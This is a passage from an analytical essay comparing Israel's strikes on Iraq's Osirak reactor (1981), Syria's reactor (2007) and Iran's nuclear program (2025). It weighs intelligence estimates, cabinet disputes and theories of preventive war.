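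### Iran's raid and the cabinet's decision

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. A week later Lewis's embassy reported hints that Israel was tempted to bomb the reactor within days, using the war as cover. On 30 September two Iranian jets attacked the site. According to USC Dornsife, the CIA judged that they had hit "only secondary buildings", but the raid frightened the French and Italian technicians away for months. On 5 October Begin told Lewis, without being asked, that Israel was not responsible.

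Looking back, Lewis was convinced that Israel had planned a strike that autumn, shelved it when the technicians left, and revived it when they came back in early 1981. He inferred this, and Begin never confirmed it to him. If he was right, Israel gave up the cover of a new war because the reactor was no longer getting closer to operation. That would fit a government that valued the chance to wait and was watching the reactor's progress.

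The cabinet still prepared to act. At a meeting on 14 October, Begin favored an attack but wanted more talks with the French and Americans first. Soon after, Ford writes, Israel's ambassador in Washington told Begin that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting and urged the ministers to decide in principle to destroy the reactor. From then on, the open question was when to attack.

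The ambassador's figure was probably wrong. The July shipment was less than half of it, and the contract reportedly allowed Iraq no more than 24 kilograms at a time. International inspectors assume that a first uranium bomb needs about 25 kilograms of U-235. Iraq already had that much according to the figure Begin heard, but only about half of it according to the delivery figures.

### Who objected, and why

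Several of the people best placed to judge the threat opposed the raid, including Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, and Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin threatened to resign. Ezer Weizman had asked the air force to plan a long-range strike when he was defense minister in 1977, but he had since changed his mind.

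Sagi and Begin disagreed mainly about how soon Iraq could produce the material for a bomb. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a study from the US National Defense University, reports that Sagi expected this to take five to ten years and wanted to keep looking for a solution short of force. Begin went by a worst case of one to two years. After Iran's raid stopped work at the site, both Sagi and Hofi pressed him to call off the attack because the danger had become less urgent.

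The strike's supporters were better placed to influence the decision. When Weizman resigned in 1980, Begin took over the defense ministry, so the cabinet lost a minister who might have argued against him. Lewis believed that the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, and the agriculture minister, Ariel Sharon, kept telling Begin that diplomacy was useless and that the chance to strike would be gone once the reactor was running.

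According to Weapons and Warfare, the raid was set for 8 May 1981, and the pilots were in their aircraft when Begin received a letter from Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor party. Peres begged him to call it off, warning that the international response would be harsh and Israel would be isolated. The letter also showed that the plan had leaked, and Begin postponed the attack.

Few people knew the date of the raid in advance. Kroeger (1981), in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*, reported that Begin summoned the ministers to his home on 7 June and that most of them learned about the raid at five o'clock that afternoon, when the planes were already on their way. They had approved an attack in principle the previous autumn but did not help choose the final date.

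Eight F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, bombed the reactor in less than two minutes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*, the planners chose a Sunday because they expected the French technicians to be at home. Most were, but the attack killed a French engineer and ten Iraqi soldiers.

### How real were the deadlines?

Begin's main public argument was that the reactor would become hot in July or September, and American officials agreed that start-up was close. Lewis wrote that the reactor was essentially ready to operate once more fuel arrived and technicians installed it. He therefore thought Begin's claim of a very narrow window to act had "credibility", if one accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability would become an unacceptable risk to Israel within one to three years.

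The reactor's start-up date did not determine how soon Iraq could build a bomb, or whether Israel could tolerate one. Sagi could accept that the reactor would start up in July and still think Israel had years to find an alternative to bombing it. Time magazine reported at the time that Israeli intelligence estimated Iraq was one year from a bomb, while nuclear regulators estimated ten. It found almost no expert who thought either estimate amounted to an imminent danger under the law.

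The claim that bombing the reactor in operation would have spread fallout over Baghdad is also in doubt. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the wrecked reactor in December 1982, rejected it. If he was right, Israel had more time to strike than it said. But Begin could still have believed the warning in 1981, and his choice depended on what he believed. Israel moved the raid to a Sunday to spare foreign technicians, so it may well have worried about civilians in Baghdad too.

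The second deadline was the Israeli election of 30 June. Ford considers domestic politics the main reason for the order to strike, but the record fits this explanation poorly. Begin was behind Peres in the polls that May, after inflation above 120 percent the year before, and a successful raid would make him look decisive. But he had been pressing Washington since July 1980, and his cabinet approved an attack that October, when the election was not due for another year. A failed raid three weeks before the vote would probably have finished him politically, as Ford accepts. Begin denied an electoral motive, though his denial proves little. Lewis seems right that electoral considerations were "not totally absent" and that Begin may also have wanted to warn Syria, which had recently moved missiles into Lebanon.

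The election could have hurried Begin even if he never thought about votes. He believed that Peres would not order the raid, and Peres's letter in May gave him good reason to. A Labor victory would then have ended the chance to bomb the reactor before it started operating. The air force could fly the mission under any prime minister, so Israel would still have had the military ability to strike. Only someone who shared Begin's view of the danger would consider Peres's caution a threat to the country.

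The French election gave Israel its best new reason in years to wait. François Mitterrand, a friend of Peres who had opposed French involvement in Iraq's nuclear program, won the presidency two days after the date set for the May raid. But Israel would soon lose its last opportunity to strike before the reactor was running, so diplomacy needed a much better chance of success to justify waiting. On 26 May Mitterrand's foreign minister said that France would honor all the agreements its previous government had signed, and Israel bombed the reactor twelve days later. The new government might have softened that position after a few months in office, but the reactor could have been running by then.

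### What Begin said about the danger

The prospect theory explanation depends on evidence that Begin saw waiting as a certain loss, and scholars usually look for it in his references to the Holocaust. German forces and their helpers had killed his parents and most of his family. Ford, drawing on a book by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon, writes that this shaped Begin's course more than anything else, and *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* says that Begin saw Hussein as another Hitler. Begin Center Diary's *1981 / 2012; Begin / Netanyahu* (2012) reproduces an Israeli newspaper report that Begin invoked the Holocaust in an emotional appeal for his ministers' approval.

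The newspaper published that report three decades after the meeting, so it is weaker evidence than minutes would be. Lewis's quotations are stronger evidence, because they show Begin describing a mortal danger in July 1980, almost a year before he had a raid to justify. Lewis also confirms that Begin never departed from that view in their talks. But Begin was trying to get Carter to put pressure on France, and sounding alarmed helped him make that case.

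Other remarks had their own purposes. According to *First Word*, a Jerusalem Post recollection by an aide who was with Begin that day, Eitan told the pilots that Israel might be destroyed if they failed. A general sending men on a dangerous flight has reason to say this whether or not he thinks it likely.

Begin made his best-known statements after the raid, and they mainly show how he wanted people to see it. Two days after the raid he told reporters that Israel had "nothing to apologize for", as Time reported, and read out an Iraqi newspaper statement that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". That December, while complaining to Lewis about American punishments, he called the raid "an act of salvation" that had saved hundreds of thousands of civilians, according to JTA's *Text of Begin's Statement*.

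The Begin Doctrine also became public after the raid. *Israel's Begin Doctrine*, an article from the US Air Force's university, defines it as the policy that Israel cannot permit any regional enemy intent on destroying it to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Ford traces the idea to guidance Begin gave his cabinet in late 1977, which would mean he held it well before the reactor was near completion. Announcing the doctrine could also deter governments in the way Debs and Monteiro describe, because a public rule that bound Begin's successors made the threat to strike future programs more believable.

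### Calculation or fear?

In a rationalist account, Israel bombed the reactor because so much of Iraq's nuclear program was in one place. Iraq had oil money and a large army, but it could not quickly turn either into a bomb. It needed this reactor, French fuel and foreign technicians, all of which would be hard to replace. Destroying a single building might therefore delay the program by years without starting a wider war. This explains why Israel left the rest of Iraq's military alone. It also explains why Israel spent years pressing France and Italy, since holding up the suppliers was a less drastic way to get the same delay.

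The military planning fits this account. In 1977 the air force tested how far a loaded F-4 could fly and found that it could barely reach Baghdad. Planners also considered a commando raid, which would have required well over 200 people and several kinds of aircraft to reach a target more than 1,000 kilometers away, and they judged it too risky. By 1980 Israel had F-16s, which could make the trip without refueling. The odds had therefore improved before the raid, and the cabinet had the option that its planners thought safest. Participants gave some of their explanations in interviews decades later, when they knew that the plan had worked, but the evidence for the change of aircraft does not depend on their memories.

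Renshon's 2006 book took a psychological approach, which has to start with Begin. He chose a worst-case estimate of how soon Iraq could build a bomb, far shorter than the estimate of his own head of military intelligence. The Holocaust was his ready example of what an enemy with the means to kill Jews would do, and he appears to have spent little time on the possibility that Hussein, like other leaders with nuclear weapons, might be deterred from using them. The 1973 war had also shaken confidence in Israel's army, which made deterrence harder to trust. Ford lists Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran among the reasons for Israeli fears, but that came after the raid and can't have influenced it.

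The rationalist account explains more of what Israel did between July 1980 and June 1981 than the other account does. Little evidence suggests that Begin knowingly accepted bad odds. Israel waited while Washington tried diplomacy, apparently paused when the technicians left, and rejected the riskier ways of attacking. Even the quarrel between Begin and Sagi can be explained without assuming they had different attitudes to risk, because they disagreed about how long Iraq needed to build a bomb.

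Psychology helps more to explain why Begin preferred the shorter estimate and why he thought an Iraqi bomb intolerable. But calculation could also have led him to these views if he believed that the state's survival was at stake. His history may have made the danger look larger or more certain than it was, and he could then have reasoned coldly about what to do. Lewis's cable supports a similar reading, since Lewis found the argument sound once he granted the premise.

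### The expected price and the actual one

Peres expected the raid to isolate Israel, and Lewis had warned of serious damage to the peace process. But officers in military intelligence expected the political fallout to be minor, although their own chief opposed the raid.

The first reactions seemed to prove the pessimists right. The US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the British that Begin "must have taken leave of his senses", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKE Washington telegram 1755 to FCO*. On 19 June the Security Council passed Resolution 487 with American support. It strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspection, and declared Iraq entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions. In September the International Atomic Energy Agency suspended technical assistance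 to Israel.

The United States suspended the imminent delivery of six F-16s because American law allowed Israel to use such aircraft only in legitimate self-defense. Ben-Zur told Jerusalem in *Telegram from Washington Embassy to Foreign Office* that harsher ideas were being discussed, including compensation for Iraq and a demand that Israel sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Weinberger favored a tough response, while Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed condemning Israel strongly but drawing "the line on punishment". Reagan approved Haig's proposal on 12 June. The administration never ruled on whether Israel had broken the law, and it lifted the suspension after about two months.

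Begin had not told Washington when he would strike, but he had warned it often, and his appeals the year before probably helped limit the consequences for Israel. In mid-June, Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, warned the president that the State Department had known about Israel's intentions under Carter. If Reagan sounded too surprised, Israel could truthfully contradict him. Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* finds that the administration softened its position as officials discovered this history.

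The raid also created problems for Egypt and the United States. Begin had met President Anwar Sadat of Egypt three days before it, and Sadat had to defend himself against charges of collusion. The raid also set back American mediation in Lebanon. CIA (1981) judged in July that the attack had badly damaged Washington's ability to bring Arabs and Israelis to the bargaining table. Israelis had most reason to fear losing their peace treaty with Egypt, but Egypt kept it.

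The raid did Israel little diplomatic damage. Peres's forecast may still have been reasonable, because the damage could have been much worse if the raid had killed the reactor crew or the White House had been less friendly. The limited damage also doesn't settle whether the raid was worth it, since Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that it set off a secret Iraqi weapons program that had not existed before.

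## Why did Israel bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 when the United States would not?

Begin had asked Washington to put pressure on Iraq's suppliers. In 2007 Ehud Olmert went further and asked the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor. President George W. Bush refused on 13 July, and Israel bombed it eight weeks later. The two countries' intelligence services had shared what they knew, so both leaders had nearly the same facts.

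### Finding the reactor

In the summer of 2006, Israeli military intelligence spotted an isolated, well-hidden building under construction in northeastern Syria. Amos Yadlin, who directed military intelligence and had flown in the Osirak raid as a young pilot, suspected a reactor and told Olmert, but he had no proof. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022), which draws on interviews with Yadlin and Olmert, reports that the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, dismissed the idea. Dagan thought Syria lacked the knowledge to build a reactor, let alone to hide one. An American satellite-imagery agency had already marked the building "enigmatic" in 2004, according to *Ex-CIA director*, Ynet's interview with Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA in 2007.

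In early March 2007, Mossad agents in Vienna copied files from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was out. The files included about three dozen color photographs taken inside the building, according to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012). The photographs showed a reactor and North Korean workers at the site. By 30 March, an Israeli intelligence report stated without qualification that Syria had set up a reactor to produce plutonium, according to Proto Thema's *Israel goes public on 2007 destruction of suspected Syrian reactor, warns region* (2018). A small team of experts checked the findings for Olmert and advised him to destroy the reactor without delay, a conclusion he had already reached.

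In mid-April Olmert sent Dagan to Washington, and soon afterwards he telephoned Bush to ask him to bomb the site. Olmert thought Syria would be less likely to hit back at the United States than at Israel, and that Iran would take an American strike as a warning. Most of Israel's general staff disagreed and wanted Israel itself to deal with Syria. On 19 June Olmert repeated the request in person and added that Israel would attack if the United States did not.

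Bush first told his officials to make sure the intelligence was right and to keep it secret. These instructions conflicted, because checking the evidence meant telling more people. The CIA tested the photographs for tampering and matched them against satellite images. It also gave the material to a "red team" of analysts who had not worked on the case and told them to argue that the building was something other than a reactor. The team concluded that it was either a reactor or a fake built to look like one.

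### Why Bush refused

Hayden told Bush and his senior advisers on 17 June that the CIA had high confidence that the site was a reactor. It had low confidence in a weapons program, because it could not find a reprocessing plant. Officials repeated this judgment to reporters in 2008. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), adds that Hayden later admitted to shaping the briefing to discourage a strike.

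Four officials who took part in the deliberations objected to this version. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), writing with Vice President Dick Cheney's former adviser John Hannah, say that Bush's advisers had few doubts about the reactor's purpose, that Hayden shared their view, and that the real argument was about policy. The two accounts are compatible, because Bush could believe that the reactor was for weapons and still be unable to tell Congress that his intelligence agencies had found a weapons program. In his memoir he recalled telling Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless the agencies would say they had. After the failed search for weapons in Iraq, he did not want to rely on a low-confidence finding.

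Cheney argued for an American strike. He had been asking for years about North Korean nuclear officials traveling to Syria, and the photographs proved him right. He thought a strike would show Syria, North Korea and Iran that the United States would not tolerate such projects. Daily Alert (2012), summarizing an interview with Elliott Abrams, who was a deputy national security adviser in 2007, reports that Cheney also wanted to rebuild America's deterrence. None of the other senior advisers supported him, and two people in the room told Woodward that Bush rolled his eyes.

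Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice agreed that the reactor should never start up, but they wanted to expose it and force Syria to dismantle it. Gates told an aide, half in jest, that each administration was allowed one preventive war against a Muslim country and this one had already fought its war. He suggested warning Olmert that a strike could endanger Israel's whole relationship with the United States. Rice feared a war with Syria and Hezbollah, and she had less confidence in Israel's army after it performed poorly against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006. She also wanted to protect talks with North Korea and a Middle East peace conference.

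The CIA considered several ways to eliminate the reactor. If Washington reported it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, President Bashar al-Assad could keep inspectors waiting while he hid the evidence. Commandos might not be able to carry enough explosives, and Syria might capture them. Stealth bombers could destroy the reactor, but the analysts thought an open attack could start a war. The agency preferred an ultimatum, in which the White House would publish the photographs, give Syria a few days or weeks to dismantle the reactor, and bomb it if Assad refused. But Assad could respond by taking the roughly 7,000 American citizens in Syria hostage.

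Bush chose diplomacy and proposed it to Olmert in a call on 13 July. Olmert refused because he expected Assad to stall until the reactor was operating. Abrams pointed out that Assad, once he knew he had been caught, could also move anti-aircraft weapons to the site or put a kindergarten next to it. Olmert told Bush that Israel would act alone. By Olmert's account, Bush replied that the United States would not get in the way and that his officials would keep quiet.

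Jeffrey Lewis, the nuclear analyst who founded Arms Control Wonk, found the refusal baffling. He could not see why the failure to find a reprocessing plant reassured anyone, since Syria might have hidden one. The refusal makes more sense if Bush expected Israel to strike. Olmert had told him as much on 19 June, and Hayden later recalled being "pretty comfortable" that Israel would do it. In that case, Israel would probably destroy the reactor and Bush would not have to explain another attack to Congress, though the United States would lose the chance to send Cheney's message. Bush seems to have been serious about the ultimatum, so he may not have planned to leave the strike to Israel, but he did nothing to stop it.

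### How long could Israel wait?

Israel had reason to strike before the reactor started up, or went hot, but nobody could predict that date to within a couple of months. Its atomic energy commission estimated that bombing a hot reactor would contaminate the Euphrates and endanger millions of people. The army recommended an attack by September or October, and it also wanted any war with Syria to come before winter. In early June the cabinet learned that Syria was building canals to carry cooling water between the reactor and the river. On 14 June the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi, reported that the site was about to turn hot, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former defense minister on Syria reactor strike*. Four days later experts told the incoming defense minister, Ehud Barak, that he had around three months. In a video released in 2008, American intelligence put start-up anywhere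 from immediately to some months away.

Barak, a former prime minister and head of the army, agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor but disagreed with almost everyone about how soon. In *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor* (Barak 2022), he recalls that the planners were ready to go within a week or two, with two plans he thought inadequate. One was a massive air attack he nicknamed "Fat Shkedi". It would surely destroy the reactor, but it meant fighting Syria's air force and air defenses and might well start a war. The other, drawn up for a different mission, was discreet but might leave the reactor standing. Barak told the planners to find a way to destroy the reactor without starting a war. About a week later, Shkedi sketched a much smaller air raid on a paper napkin and said it would take a little over a month to prepare.

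This was a sensible reason to wait. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose destroying the reactor is worth 100 and a war would subtract 50. A big raid with a 40 percent chance of starting a war is worth 80, and a small one with a 10 percent chance is worth 95. Waiting for the small raid is then better as long as the risk of missing the window altogether is below about 16 percent. Barak also kept the big raid ready in case the secret leaked, and asked whether he would know if the window began to close early. His advisers said he absolutely would. If they were right, he could wait at almost no risk, because he could fall back on the big raid. Olmert and the intelligence chiefs were much less willing to count on a timely warning.

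Many of them also suspected Barak's motives. An official commission was investigating the 2006 Lebanon war, and its interim report in April had harshly criticized Olmert. A poll in mid-June suggested that an election would cut Olmert's party from 29 seats to 11 and raise Barak's from 19 to 29. Olmert worried that Barak wanted to delay the raid until the commission's final report, expected around the end of the year, forced Olmert from office, so that Barak could take the credit. Yadlin was convinced that Barak had an ulterior motive, but Shkedi found that hard to believe of someone with Barak's record.

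Barak calls the charge "complete nonsense". He writes that on 3 August he ordered the army to have the two new plans ready by 1 September, which makes little sense if he hoped to hold out until winter. This is Barak's own account, but Israel did use the small raid, which it could not have done in June. At the time, American officials gave another explanation for the delay, telling ABC News that Israel had held back at Washington's strong urging (*High Level Debate Stalled Syria Air Strike*, 2007).

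The quarrel peaked in August. At a cabinet meeting on the 1st, a general began to read out the army's recommendation to strike as soon as possible. Barak ordered him to stop, and Olmert took the general's notes and read them aloud himself. Barak says officers had no right to bring the cabinet a recommendation their minister had not seen. In another meeting, according to Barak, Olmert and others warned that a leak and a running reactor would lead unstoppably to a Syrian bomb, and that panicked Israelis would flee abroad. Barak replied that if Israel had discovered the reactor when it was already running, it would have found a way to destroy it then. His colleagues were appalled because he sounded willing to let it start. Makovsky reports that Barak went further and argued that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the Euphrates.

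On 8 August Olmert reviewed the arguments with the ministers again. He accepted that a strike might lead to war with Syria but thought the risk worth taking against an existential threat. According to Barak, an exchange of letters settled most of the dispute by the middle of the month. Soil samples that commandos had brought back from near the site contained traces of uranium, which the Israelis took as a sign that the reactor would soon start up. On 31 August Olmert told his commanders that the cabinet would vote on 5 September.

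The day before the cabinet vote, an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about a reactor in Syria. The army chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, now wanted to attack on the night of the vote, before the story came out. The cabinet approved the raid and left the method and timing to Olmert, Barak and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni. Avi Dichter, the minister for internal security, abstained. Wertman says Dichter wanted the whole cabinet to have the final say on when and how to strike, so he may not have opposed the bombing itself. Olmert, Barak and Livni met straight after the cabinet meeting and ordered the small raid for that night.

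### A raid that Assad could ignore

The risk of war was much greater in 2007 than in 1981. As Yadlin explains in *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, Iraq had no border with Israel, had no missiles that could reach it, and was already at war with Iran. Syria bordered Israel and had an arsenal of missiles and chemical weapons.

The Israelis noticed that Assad had as much reason as they did to keep the reactor secret. Syria had broken its treaty obligations by building it without telling international inspectors, and Assad had hidden it even from his defense minister and chief of staff. If a raid destroyed a remote building at night and nobody claimed it, he could tell Syrians that nothing important had happened, but if he retaliated, he would have to explain what Israel had hit. Psychologists who had studied Assad for the Israeli army thought he might stay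 quiet if Israel did not corner him in public. Officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial".

It affected how Israel carried out the raid. The planners chose a small force, and the pilots had orders not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless they interfered with the mission. Afterwards Israel said nothing and asked Egypt and Jordan to do the same. In Washington, Cheney wanted to make North Korea's role public, but Rice persuaded Bush to respect Israel's request for silence.

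Ashkenazi told the cabinet on 5 September that the chance of war was low. Yadlin agreed, provided Israel did not embarrass Assad publicly. Neither man seems to have given a number. The Jerusalem Post's *Olmert* reported that Yadlin had told ministers earlier that year that Syria was unlikely to start a full-scale war, but that the chances were high that it "would respond militarily to Israeli acts". He had been talking about Israeli actions in general, but his September forecast depended heavily on Israel's plan to attack a secret reactor without claiming responsibility.

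This also helps explain why CIA analysts were more pessimistic than Dagan. They thought that Assad, humiliated by his forced withdrawal from Lebanon in 2005, would go to war rather than accept another public embarrassment. Dagan thought Assad would do nothing if the attack stayed secret. The analysts had mostly been considering an open American bombing, so both forecasts could have been right.

Israel also prepared for war in case its silence did not prevent one. Barak ordered the army in July to prepare for a possible war with Syria and Hezbollah, and he says that in August an American ship delivered 35,000 tons of munitions and spare parts he had requested. The cabinet's resolution mentioned the possibility of war. Ashkenazi told Ben-Yishai and Somfalvi (*Ashkenazi*) that after the planes landed he looked out over Tel Aviv and hoped he would not have to wake the residents with sirens.

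Syria announced that it had driven off Israeli planes and that the munitions they dropped in the desert had hurt no one. But the raid had killed at least ten workers, by Makovsky's account, and perhaps as many as three dozen. Assad put mobile missiles on alert but did not fire them, as the Israelis had predicted. He had stayed out of the Lebanon war the year before, though, so he might have held back even if Israel had boasted about the raid.

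Olmert's silence about the raid suggests that his popularity was not his main concern. A leader who bombs a reactor to win back voters would normally want to tell them about it, as Begin did in 1981, but Olmert gave up most of the credit to reduce the risk of war. Aaron David Miller, a former American peace negotiator, told JTA soon after the raid that Israel needed to restore its deterrence, especially under such an unpopular prime minister.

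### Two governments, one set of facts

In INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, Yadlin and David Siman-Tov conclude that Israel and the United States agreed on the facts but interpreted them differently. Israel considered a reactor in a hostile neighboring country an unacceptable threat already. The Americans saw that Syria still needed time to build a reprocessing plant and a missile that could carry a warhead.

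Declining-power theory easily explains the difference. A Syrian bomb would have greatly changed the balance between Syria and Israel but hardly affected the balance between Syria and the United States. The United States was also fighting two wars and feared a third. By the strike test, Israel would avoid far more harm each year than the United States would, and a small, deniable raid did Israel less harm than an open attack would have done the United States. But almost any theory would predict that the more threatened country is readier to strike, so this case is weak evidence for declining-power theory.

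Bush's decision in 2007 is more revealing when compared with his own in 2003, when he went to war over an Iraqi program that did not exist. This time he had photographs from inside a real reactor, yet he declined to bomb a single building. Debs and Monteiro's theory can explain the change, since they argue that Washington expected the Iraq war to be easy, and by 2007 Bush knew how hard such a war could be. Their theory is less able to explain why he wanted his intelligence agencies to certify a weapons program before he would attack. A leader weighing the odds of a weapons program against the harm from a war does not need that certification, and most of his advisers already believed there was a program. The demand makes more sense as politics, because after Iraq Bush would have had to defend an attack to a public and a Congress that no longer trusted claims about weapons programs.

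Prospect theory explains the two leaders' choices better if it considers how each saw the loss from waiting than if it simply predicts that leaders gamble when things are going badly. Bush was mired in Iraq and Olmert was discredited by Lebanon, but only Olmert struck. Olmert told Bush that Israel could not live with a Syrian reactor, so for him waiting meant a certain loss. Hayden's "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program made the loss look uncertain to Bush, and his advisers worried most about another war. In the worked choice earlier, a leader who saw the loss from waiting as uncertain preferred to wait. But a lower chance of a weapons program also reduces the expected harm from waiting, so a president who weighed only expected harm would have become more reluctant to strike too.

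### Olmert in 2006 and 2007

A prospect-theory study of Olmert's previous big decision offers another way to look at his decision to bomb the reactor. On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters crossed into Israel, killed three soldiers and captured two. Israel responded with a military operation that became a 34-day war, and the official commission later faulted Olmert for acting hastily. *When risky decisions are not surprising*, an article in Cooperation and Conflict, disputes that criticism. It argues that Olmert effectively made the decision at the framing stage, when people settle what they stand to gain or lose, and that his choice was consistent with loss aversion.

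Part of this fits 2007 well. Olmert decided that the reactor had to be destroyed as soon as he saw the evidence, and nobody in the Israeli debate seems to have argued for living with it. Barak opened his remarks in meetings by declaring that Israel must and would destroy it. The framing had settled whether to strike before the cabinet discussed it. But the ministers would also have agreed quickly if they had all calculated that a nuclear-armed Assad was far worse than a raid.

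The study's reasoning does not fit the rest of the decision well. In 2006 the soldiers were already dead or captured, and the government adopted an old contingency plan within hours. Barak says ministers did not realize they were starting a war. In 2007 the loss was still in the future, and Israel spent almost six months checking the evidence, asking the Americans to act, redesigning the raid and stockpiling munitions. Memories of Lebanon made some ministers more careful. At a heated meeting in August, Deputy Prime Minister Shaul Mofaz asked his colleagues whether they were crazy and whether this was a replay of the last war.

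The readiness to launch "Fat Shkedi" in June comes closest to the gamble that prospect theory predicts, because Olmert and the army leadership were willing to run a serious risk of war to destroy the reactor at once. But they had just heard that it was about to start operating, and if they believed that, waiting for a better plan would have looked reckless. By September they had a plan with much better odds, and they used it.

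## Why did Israel attack Iran in June 2025?

Israel's raids in 1981 and 2007 each hit a single building in one attack. Iran's program was spread across enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Fordow was too deep for any Israeli bomb to reach. Iran also had scientists who knew how to rebuild the program. Israel's attack on 13 June 2025 therefore began a war, which lasted twelve days and killed more than a thousand people. Netanyahu had wanted to strike Iran since at least 2010, so the main question is why he did it in 2025.

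### The situation on 12 June

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was growing fast. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 408.6 kilograms on 17 May, almost 50 percent more than in their February report, according to Fortune (2025). The agency later estimated that the stock had reached about 440 kilograms when the bombing began.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years, with 19 of the 35 members in favor. The resolution, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Some of the activities were about two decades old, and the board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. But three days earlier, the IAEA (2025) had told the board that it could not determine whether the undeclared material was still outside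 its inspectors' control.

Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Inspectors later learned that the site was at Isfahan. Iran also promised to install faster centrifuges at Fordow, according to its state news agency, IRNA (2025).

Iran and the United States were still negotiating when Israel attacked. They had held five rounds of talks and were deadlocked over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. President Donald Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and that deadline expired on 12 June, according to the BESA Center.

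The board's vote came too late to explain the attack. Eran Lerman, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, writes in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that the government decided on the operation on 9 June, and that the agency's criticism gave legitimacy to Israel's sense of urgency but did not cause it.

### Was Iran building a bomb?

American intelligence agencies thought Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate this on 25 March 2025 and added that Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not authorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003, according to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025). In their written assessment, the agencies also said that pressure on him to restart the program had probably grown, according to Tollast's *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (2025).

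Israeli and American analysts had much the same evidence. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) reports that in early 2024 both governments detected Iranian scientists doing computer modeling and work on explosives and metals that could help build a weapon. By July the American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Around the turn of the year the scientists reportedly began exploring a cruder bomb that they could finish sooner. American officials concluded from this that Iran could move faster if Khamenei ordered a weapon. The Israelis were more alarmed but also believed he had not ordered one, according to *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, a Washington Post investigation by Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet.

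Israel showed its allies a dossier with two claims that surprised a well-informed outside expert. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* describes them, citing an authoritative source. The first was that Iranian scientists had hidden some nuclear material from inspectors, though its enrichment level was unclear. The second was that the scientists were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force, apparently to prepare for fitting a warhead to a missile. This would have been a serious step if the scientists were telling the commanders about their secret work for the first time. But the meeting was only planned, and mounting a warhead could still have taken Iran a long time.

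Monash Lens goes further and states that Israel intercepted proof of successful weapons experiments. That is hard to reconcile with what Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, told the Post, which was that there was never a "smoking gun" showing new progress on banned weapons work. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said on the fifth day of the war that his agency had seen no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

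After the war began, Israeli officials spoke of a "point of no return", after which they could not stop an Iranian dash for a bomb. One official asked the Post's reporters what would happen if Iran made that dash and Israel failed to notice. Debs and Monteiro's theory depends on this fear. But Israel had unusually good intelligence on Iran's program. It had agents inside Natanz and Fordow and knew where the leading scientists slept. Brewer thinks Iran's threats to build a bomb if attacked failed to deter Israel's leaders partly because they were confident they would detect a dash in time.

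The Jerusalem Post (2025), which had access to senior decision-makers, concluded that the talk of a point of no return was at least partly spin. Netanyahu himself gave a less dramatic estimate in his speech on 13 June, saying that Iran could produce a weapon in a year, or perhaps within a few months.

Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, thought the Israeli and American intelligence services might well have agreed with each other and disagreed with their own leaders. Both services believed Iran was becoming more able to build a bomb but had not decided to build one. Whether that justified a war was a judgment about risk, and better intelligence might not have settled it.

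### Why Israel held back in 2024

The Israeli army had long thought that a strike on Iran would delay an Iranian bomb by only a few years and draw Israel into a difficult war with Hezbollah, according to *The untold story of the Iran war* (Ilnai, 2025). Hezbollah had a huge stock of rockets on Israel's northern border, and its main use to Iran was to deter such a strike.

That changed in the autumn of 2024. In September, Israel detonated explosives hidden in Hezbollah's pagers and killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. According to Brewer, it also destroyed about two-thirds of Hezbollah's rockets and missiles. On 26 October, in response to an Iranian missile barrage, Israeli aircraft wrecked Iran's best air defenses, its S-300 batteries, and twelve large mixers used to make solid missile fuel. After Assad fell in December, Israel destroyed what was left of Syria's defenses and could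 fly freely over the country. By then Iran had fired on Israel twice and done little damage, so Israelis had learned that their own defenses worked.

In terms of the strike test, these events made a strike more likely to succeed and reduced the harm Israel could expect from retaliation, but they did not increase how long a strike would delay Iran's nuclear program.

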